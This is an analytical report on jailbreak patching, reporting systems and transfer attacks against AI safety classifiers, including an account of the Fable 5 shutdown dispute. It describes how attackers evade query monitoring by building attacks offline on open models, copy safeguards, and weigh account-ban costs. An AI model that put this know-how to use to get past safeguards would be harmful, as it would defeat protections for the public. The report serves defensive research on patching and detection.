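A provider that fails to detect a jailbreak search can still patch the resulting jailbreak, by changing the safeguards so that the jailbreak stops working for everyone. A patch works however many accounts the attacker has, and the provider doesn't have to decide who is an attacker. But the provider must learn that the jailbreak exists, and the patch has to cover more than the exact wording the provider saw.

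### Blocking a prompt or removing a weakness

The simplest patch rejects any prompt that contains a distinctive phrase from the jailbreak, or that matches a pattern allowing for small changes to that phrase. A narrow pattern rarely blocks innocent prompts, but an attacker can often evade it by rewording the jailbreak.

A provider can also retrain its safety classifier on the jailbreak. If another language model first writes hundreds of variants, the classifier can learn what they have in common instead of memorising one text.

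Retraining the main model to refuse addresses the problem more directly, but it is slow. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a model's safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks because retraining a large model is so expensive. A provider can update a separate classifier far more often.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in plain English but answers the same request in code. Blocking one coded message stops only that message. A classifier trained on many messages in that code might stop them all, but the attacker can switch to another code. The model can still interpret coded requests but fails to detect that they are harmful, and this weakness remains until training makes it treat coded and plain requests alike.

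### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a patch works against jailbreaks beyond the examples used to build it. Their benchmark covers six kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR, coded requests and conversations that drift towards a forbidden subject. They gave each defence a few successful examples of each kind, then tested it on new jailbreaks of the same kind and on unseen variants. For coded requests, the examples used two codes and the unseen variant used a third.

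The defences protected GPT-4o and two small open models, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 checking the prompts. For each kind of jailbreak, a language model wrote 1,000 variants that copied an example's style but made a different harmful request. The best defence retrained Llama Guard on these variants and on ordinary prompts. With one example of each kind, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for new jailbreaks of the same kind and by 93.6% for unseen variants.

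Blocking text patterns also worked well on jailbreaks of the same kind, cutting their success rate more than 15-fold after one example. But it lost much more of its effect on the unseen variants than retraining did.

Most of the benefit of retraining came from the generated variants. Across the two tests, 12% of attacks still succeeded when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 variants of each kind. A provider that patches only the prompt it has seen therefore gives up a lot of protection.

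These results probably overstate how well the method works. Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants in advance, so no attacker searched for gaps in the retrained classifier. They acknowledge that someone who knew how the provider responds might design attacks to get around it. They also assumed that the provider would recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happened, which is often the main difficulty.

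The measured harm to innocent users was small, but the test was easy. The innocent prompts came from WildChat, after filters had removed inappropriate messages. Those filters probably also removed many borderline prompts that a retrained classifier would wrongly block. The classifier had also trained on other WildChat prompts, so it may partly have learned to recognise text from that dataset.

### A detector that trains on its own labels

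Jailbreaks change as models improve and people share new tricks, so a provider has to keep patching. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a detector goes out of date, using data from February to December 2023. The data included 19,650 innocent prompts from real chatbot users and about 900 jailbreaks from JailbreakHub, a collection that Shen and colleagues gathered from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites.

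Piet and colleagues made another 3,000 jailbreaks to simulate what people might have used. They drew ten prompts a day from 76 on the website JailbreakChat, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-rising votes, and attached a different harmful request to each.

Researchers trained a detector on human-labelled data from the first month. They left one version unchanged and retrained another on its own labels for each week's prompts.

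| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Training the detector on its own labels worked as well as training it on human ones, which matters because no provider could label all its traffic by hand. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector already recognised most of each week's new prompts and could learn their small differences. The dataset probably helped too, because its 3,000 samples were drawn from 76 prompts. Each prompt appeared about 39 times on average, so in most weeks many of the jailbreaks had already appeared with other requests attached.

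The self-trained detector needed good initial training. When people labelled only the first week's data, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, while a detector retrained on human labels missed 0.2%. With only that first week labelled, retraining every two months instead of every week gave no improvement over never retraining.

The method also fails against new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks missing from the training data. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful replies and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. A detector that trains on its own labels makes this worse, because it labels a missed jailbreak as harmless and then trains on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector.

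Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that looks for the effect of a jailbreak instead of its wording. It works on prompts that have already produced a harmful reply:

1. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
2. The detector combines that text with ten other harmful requests and sends them to a small model.
3. If the replies cover at least five different kinds of harm, the detector flags the text as a universal jailbreak.

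This detector caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. Its false positive rate was 1%, which is high for automatic blocking but more tolerable for alerting staff. It could supply the first example that Peng and colleagues' method needs.

The data also roughly shows how long public jailbreaks stayed in circulation. The detector trained only on the first month still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month, at a 0.1% false positive rate, so the later jailbreaks must have looked much like the early ones. This similarity is partly a result of the sampling, since about half the daily draws were based on accumulated votes, which favour old prompts. Votes are also weak evidence that a prompt still worked, because people can keep sharing a famous jailbreak long after a provider has blocked it.

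### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 needed an urgent patch, and the model went offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of it with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners.

Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, which Moussouris describes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They gave Claude models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also produced code in one case that showed how to exploit a flaw.

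Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding after White House officials encouraged him to. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five more companies called officials, and that the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

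That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

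In the government's account, Anthropic wouldn't act on a warning. James (2026) reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had "refused" to fix the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

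Part of the dispute was about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It said the Amazon technique got some of these requests through, but nothing dangerous. Moussouris regarded the prompts as defensive and denied that the technique was a bypass at all. Anthropic had already rejected another researcher's claim to have jailbroken the model at launch, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*.

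The safeguards failed in a narrow sense, because the model refused a task and then did closely related work under a different description. The evidence that this gave attackers anything new is much weaker. CyberScoop reported that some security experts saw no proof that anyone had reached the capabilities officials were worried about. However, Anthropic made the comparison with other models itself, and it gave Moussouris the report. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

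### What the patch changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

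The 99% figure covers the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no figure for reworded versions, so it is unclear how much of the underlying weakness the classifier removed. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more coding and debugging requests that are harmless, but doesn't say how many more.

The patch may also keep little information from an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so the user might still get much the same answer.

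Moussouris argued that no patch could remove this weakness without making the model worse at repairing software, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Retraining on more examples wouldn't solve that problem, because attackers and defenders can use identical prompts. She later complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stopped defenders from doing their work. Kahn (2026) reported that Moussouris considered the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

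After the shutdown, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such findings, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a cyber jailbreak on how far it goes beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon technique would probably get 0. Reviewers can raise the level, for example when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to patch, but they can't lower it.

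A jailbreak can become less serious as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but one that did so today would score 0 for severity because every scanner already detects it. Such a scale could help providers decide what to patch first, although they would still be grading failures in their own products.

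### Reporting a jailbreak

Providers learn about some jailbreaks from their own monitoring and others from people who report them. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, under the confidentiality agreements mentioned earlier. The company grades each submission and decides what to pay and what to fix.

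Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open but doesn't pay. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement. They can publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and promises to start deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

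Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the wider system for reporting jailbreaks is broken. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

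They also object to the confidentiality agreements, which can last indefinitely, even after the company has fixed the problem. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the others. Companies have a reason to understate their failures, and they grade submissions against rubrics that researchers can't see. Some researchers respond by posting jailbreaks publicly, which helps attackers until a patch arrives.

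Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, so a reporting programme isn't the right tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this reply for jailbreaks with a recognisable style. Google's argument is stronger when the weakness is an ability that customers want, as with Fable 5 and code repair. Even then, a company needs the report to know about the weakness.

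Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading rubrics, accept reports all year and limit confidentiality to the time needed for a fix. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report, warn all the affected companies at once and publish how long each took to fix the problem. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role for software flaws since 1988. A tool called FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, already sends the center reports about AI models, but the project is at an early stage and companies can choose not to take part.

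### How long a jailbreak stays useful

If providers patch quickly, an attacker has to keep paying for new searches. In the earlier ban calculation, a Boundary Point Jailbreaking search against Claude cost about $33,000 in accounts and $330 in queries. A jailbreak patched after 90 days would cost the attacker about $370 a day, and one patched after 14 days would cost about $2,400 a day.

But one such search produced 135 usable prefixes, and an attacker can hold most of them back. The next table assumes that the attacker uses one prefix at a time and that the provider notices and patches each one after 14 days.

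| Effect of each patch | Time until all 135 prefixes stop working | Search cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only the prefix in use | 1,890 days | $18 |
| Also stops half of the others that still work | about 98 days | about $340 |
| Stops all of them | 14 days | about $2,400 |

A patch that generalises even moderately well therefore cuts the time the attacker's supply lasts from more than five years to about three months. Nobody has published figures showing which row is closest to the truth. The UK institute's team argues that no patch can fix Boundary Point Jailbreaking as a single flaw, while Anthropic's early tests suggested that training on some prefixes may help a classifier recognise others.

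The assumption that the provider notices within 14 days is optimistic for a jailbreak that one careful person keeps private. Public jailbreaks are much easier to notice, as are those that a reseller like Kriminal adds to every customer's request. Patching published jailbreaks therefore does more to stop casual users than to stop someone who can pay for a private search.

How much a patch helps also depends on how fast the provider deploys it and how fast the attacker works. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and asks for one a day. If the provider notices on the tenth day and takes 14 more to deploy a patch, the attacker gets 24 answers. If the attacker asks all 60 questions in one afternoon, the patch comes too late. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that quick patching works best when serious harm requires long use of the jailbroken model, and may be inadequate when a single answer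 can do great damage.

The Fable 5 patch is an unusual example of these delays, because the model was offline while Anthropic worked on the patch. A provider that keeps its model running has to either accept some misuse during the repair or block a broad range of requests until it has a more precise patch. Attackers can also try a patched jailbreak on another company's model, where it may still work if nobody has told that company about it.

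## How much does working offline on an open model hide an attacker?

Anyone who downloads an open model can search for jailbreaks on it with no account, no rate limit and no provider watching. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a jailbreak on this surrogate model and then tries it on the closed target. This can work because developers train models on similar text in similar ways, so different models may share weaknesses.

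A stateful detector can only compare queries that reach it, so it can't detect offline work, even with a better similarity measure or a larger query store. When Chen and colleagues introduced their detector in 2019, they wrote that it "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", their name for attacks that run entirely offline.

### Building, testing and using a jailbreak

An attacker has to build the jailbreak, test it on the target and then use it, and working offline hides only the building. Suppose someone tries 50,000 prompts on an open model and sends the 20 best to a commercial one. One of them works, and the attacker uses it to ask 60 harmful questions. The provider never sees the 50,000 attempts, but it receives the other 80 queries. The 20 tests look like a very short jailbreak search, in which most prompts fail and some are flagged. The 60 questions look like those of anyone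 else with a finished jailbreak.

An attacker can build a jailbreak without the provider seeing any queries only if a suitable surrogate for the target already exists. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes an attacker who makes a surrogate by querying a commercial chatbot and training a copy of its safeguards on the responses. The provider receives all of those queries, so it could look for them with the methods that detect model copying.

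A copied safeguard can also be a poor guide to the real one, because the two can agree on nearly all ordinary text and still differ on the unusual text that an attack produces. In *HateBench* (2025), copies of hate-speech detectors agreed with the originals about 94% to 96% of the time. Attacks on the copy of Google's Perspective fooled that copy 99.2% of the time, but they fooled Perspective itself only 47.1% of the time. A replication, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), found that such attacks typically fooled the real detectors 21% to 52% of the time, less often than direct attacks did.

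In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) give a rare estimate of how many queries remain visible. They protected Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. They then built an attack on a simpler pair of classifiers and transferred it to this system. It succeeded on 33% of a set of clearly harmful requests, with up to 40 visible queries per request. A direct search against the real classifiers had a 71% success rate but took 507 hours on a high-end chip, compared with 15 for the transfer attack.

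McKenzie and colleagues note that monitoring would be less likely to catch the transfer attack. But they saved time by checking candidates against the target's individual classifiers before the final test. An attacker on a commercial service would have to run such checks through the whole system, so the provider would see more than 40 queries. The 33% success rate also comes from an open system they built themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would beat a company's safeguards.

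### How often transferred jailbreaks work

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023), which introduced GCG, made transfer attacks on chatbots widely known. Zou and colleagues used small open models to build suffixes, strings of odd-looking text added to the end of a harmful request. They tried up to four suffixes on each of 388 requests and succeeded on 86.6% of them against GPT-3.5, 46.9% against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. The target model's provider would see at most four queries per request.

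Suffixes of this kind have transferred much less well to later models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improved on GCG and reached a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models stayed low. Attacks that use ordinary language transfer better. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several methods using the same surrogate, Qwen3-8B. On OpenAI's o4-mini, prompts from GCG worked 2% of the time, those from PAIR 18.7%, and those from the paper's own method 64%.

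Two other papers tested transfer to more recent closed models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 simulated conversations that had fully jailbroken gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them unchanged on the closed models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built its attacks on Qwen2.5-14B. The table combines these results with those of the best method on Qwen3-8B.

| Surrogate | Closed target | Success rate |
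|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 64.0% |

These rates are high enough that a provider can't dismiss transfer attacks, but they depend heavily on what counts as a success. The figures for gpt-oss-120b count every answer that scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. If only a 5 counts, the rate falls from 70% to 17.5% for GPT-5 and from 17.5% to 7.5% for Opus 4.7. The surrogate also scored the answers, and with only 40 attacks, one success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

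A transfer rate means little unless we also know how often the target answers the same requests without the attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a small open model to make an attack image to send with harmful requests. GPT-5 gave harmful answers 26% of the time with the image and 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 20% of the time with the image and 30% without it.

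None of these results involves a universal jailbreak against the strongest deployed classifiers. Davies and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that they knew of no transfer attack that had produced one against either system they broke with Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ). Someone may have found one that way and kept it private, but both systems had been through bug bounties, which gave people good reasons to look for one and report it.

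### Why practice on a weak model helps less

Attacks transfer more easily from a well-defended model to a weak one than the other way round. The largest test of this used indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a contest with 464 participants and 13 models, then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models.

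Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, but there were only 44 of them. Contestants could also adapt a successful attack to other models, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they were. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten, so some transfers probably failed because the attacks were unreliable.

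*ContextualJailbreak* found a similar pattern among open models. Conversations that worked on gpt-oss-120b also worked on gpt-oss-20b 72% of the time, but only 24% transferred in the other direction. Attacks built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 worked on 64% of tries against Llama 3.1 70B, but on only 16% against the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. How a developer trains a model to refuse seems to matter more than the model's size.

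*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier contest, found that attacks often transferred between models and attributed this to shared weaknesses. There too, attacks transferred better when they had worked on models that were hard to break, such as OpenAI's o3. *APort Vault* (2026) found much less transfer when it replayed 2,809 attempts to make AI agents send unauthorised payments. At the levels where the agents had instructions to refuse, only 83 attempts beat any of the 14 models. Of those, 43 beat just one model, and none beat more than five.

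How well an attack transfers also depends on how similar the two models are. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairs drawn from 20 open models. The more alike two models were in how they represented text internally, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Very similar pairs never showed weak transfer. An attacker can't measure this similarity for a closed model, because its internal representations are secret.

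A strong closed model would be the best place to develop an attack that works widely, but its provider can watch the attacker's queries. The attacker can avoid this by working on an open model, though the resulting attack may exploit a weakness that the target's developer has already fixed.

Searching for longer on the surrogate doesn't reliably make a suffix work better on the target. Zou and colleagues found that transfer to closed models improved during the first half of a search, then got worse as the suffix became more specialised to the open models. The search's measure of progress kept improving or levelled off, so an attacker who never tested the suffix on the target wouldn't have noticed the decline.

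### How many tries the provider can see

If each finished candidate has a chance *p* of working on the target, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *q* visible tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*q*

With 20 tries, a 2% success rate gives the attacker a 33% chance, but a 0.1% success rate gives only 2%.

| Chance that one try works | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
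| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 15% | 56% | 96% | almost 100% |

At the 15% success rate that *ContextualJailbreak* measured on Sonnet 4.6, an attacker would hardly need to worry about detection. At a 0.1% success rate, they would need about 700 tries for an even chance of at least one success. If most of those tries triggered flags, a provider that bans accounts after 100 flags would probably ban several of the attacker's accounts.

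The formula overstates the attacker's chances because the tries aren't independent. Candidates from one surrogate tend to exploit the same weaknesses, so they will probably all fail if the target lacks those weaknesses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the target shares the surrogate's weakness. If it does, each candidate has a 20% chance of working, and if it doesn't, none will work. The average success rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 10% × 98.8%, or about 10%, instead of the 33% given by the formula.

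Zou and colleagues' 2023 results give a rough measure of this effect. On GPT-4, three of their suffixes had success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If the suffixes had succeeded independently, at least one of the three would have worked on about 65% of requests. The actual figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix to try. The combined rate was also lower than independence would predict on GPT-3.5 and both Claude models, but not on Google's PaLM 2.

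An attacker could improve the odds by using each refusal to choose or change the next candidate. But this would be an ordinary jailbreak search with a good starting point, and it would give a detector a sequence of related queries to examine. For example, Chen and colleagues' partly offline attack on images still used 8,192 visible queries.

### Stealth against reliability

The best argument for working offline is that it removes most of the evidence. *Q-FAKER* (2025) presents an attack on text classifiers that doesn't query the target while building its examples, and warns that large numbers of queries "could easily be detected as suspicious actions". The benefit depends on how easily a defender would have noticed a direct search.

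Working offline could save an attacker most of the accounts that a search as large as BPJ would otherwise lose to bans. Under the assumptions of the earlier ban calculation, BPJ's search against Claude uses up about $33,000 worth of accounts. If an attacker instead built candidates offline, one in 1,000 worked and every failure triggered a flag, the attacker would need 1,000 visible tries on average and lose about ten accounts, worth $100. In the STACK experiment, ten runs took 15 hours of computing. At that rate, 1,000 runs would take 1,500 hours and cost $4,500 at an assumed $3 an hour.

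So a transfer attack could fail 99.9% of the time and still need far fewer queries than BPJ. The unreliability of transfer matters only if the success rate is extremely low or the candidates all fail together, which may well be the case against the strongest classifiers. The 1,500 hours are also a guess, because STACK attacked small open classifiers and each candidate might take much more work against a stronger target.

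*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) called transfer a major vulnerability because no black-box method could then generate universal jailbreaks for large frontier models. BPJ has since done this and has succeeded against the strongest classifiers, although its repeated queries make it easier to detect than transfer. Transfer has no demonstrated success against those classifiers.

Working offline hides far fewer queries when the search is small. PAIR's original averages were 10 to 56 queries per success, so a transfer attack would use fewer visible queries only if more than about 2% to 10% of its candidates worked. Franco found attacks that succeeded in one or two rounds, which leaves almost no queries to hide. An attacker who wants the answer to one weakly protected question has little reason to set up a surrogate.

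Stealth is therefore most valuable for universal jailbreaks against strong classifiers, where the evidence that transfer works is also weakest. A provider shouldn't rely on transfer remaining difficult there, because a better method raised the transfer rate on o4-mini from 2% to 64% without a better surrogate, and a newly released open model could resemble the target more closely.

### Defences that don't need a query history

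A provider can run the same offline attacks as an attacker and train its own model to resist them. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers. Chen and colleagues combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on correctly labelled altered images generated from several other models. The success rate fell from 73.8% to 14.4% for a simple transfer attack, from 59.1% to 16.4% for a stronger one, and from 14% to 5% for the partly offline attack.

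The training also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%. Li and colleagues similarly recommended combining Blacklight with training on transferred examples.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, found a way to reduce this cost by defending only against attacks from public models. They describe the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses a public model and an attack method, and the defender chooses how to train. The defender minimises

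*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + π₁*L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*) + π₂*L*(*f*(*x*₂), *y*) + …

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* an ordinary image and *y* its correct label. Each *x*ᵢ is an altered version built with one combination of public model and attack method, πᵢ is that combination's weight, and *L* measures how wrong the classifier's output is. Because the altered images are made with other models, they don't have to be remade as the classifier changes, as they do in ordinary adversarial training.

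In a small example with four public models, a defender could get 73% of altered images right by training a separate classifier against each model and picking one of the classifiers at random. A single classifier trained against all four models got at least 90% right, whichever public model the attacker chose. For the full test, Sitawarin and colleagues trained against only three or four public models, then let the attacker choose the most effective combination from 24 public models and 11 methods.

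On ImageNet, PubDef classified about 62% of images correctly under the worst attack, compared with 36% for the best earlier defence. Its accuracy on ordinary images was about 78%, only two points below an undefended classifier. But PubDef relies on something else to stop direct searches, such as a detector that monitors queries. Feng and colleagues broke the leading detectors in the same year, so combining PubDef with one of them would still leave a gap against direct searches.

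A chatbot provider could do the equivalent by collecting jailbreaks that work on popular open models and training its safety classifier on them before anyone tries them on the product. The Rapid Response results suggest that a few examples can protect against many jailbreaks of a similar style. The provider doesn't have to wait for a report, and it can use open models to generate as many examples as its budget allows. An attacker with a new method would still have an advantage until the provider discovered it.

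Providers can also make their safeguards harder to imitate. McKenzie and colleagues recommend training classifiers on private data or from a non-public model, and not releasing those classifiers or closely related ones. A separate moderation service that customers can query would also give attackers something to practise on. But withholding classifiers deprives smaller developers of tools that help them protect their own products.

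STACK's transfer attack relied on text that came after the harmful part of a reply. It wouldn't work against a classifier that checks each reply as the model writes it, because the classifier would reach the harmful part first. But such a classifier may let the customer read the start of a harmful answer before it intervenes, and someone could try to piece together the rest from several replies.

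A good stateless classifier can block many transferred attacks without knowing where they came from. *Snare* (2026) tested an attack designed to transfer well between models. Without a defence, it succeeded on 89% of requests to a small Qwen model and 81% to Vicuna. Screening each prompt with the open classifier WildGuard cut these rates to 0% and 1%, while Llama Guard cut them only to 41% and 49%. However, the attack wasn't designed to fool either classifier. In the STACK experiments, the best pair of classifiers also stopped every attempt by an attack aimed only at the model, but failed a third of the time when the attack targeted classifiers as well.

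Snare's own defence retrains a model so that automated searches for suffixes tend to settle on rare phrases chosen by the defender. Most of these suffixes fail, and those that work often contain a phrase that identifies them. The phrases appeared in 109 of 124 successful jailbreaks, including all 91 from the attack designed for transfer. None of the suffixes built on the original models worked on the retrained versions.

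A company that releases an open model could set such traps in it, then look for the phrases in queries to its closed models. Finding them would be some evidence that an attacker had worked offline on the open model. An attacker could avoid the traps by choosing another open model, and the defence doesn't address jailbreaks written in ordinary language, which now transfer better than suffixes. False alarms could also be a problem, because the paper's cut-off allows up to 20% of ordinary prompts to count as suspicious.
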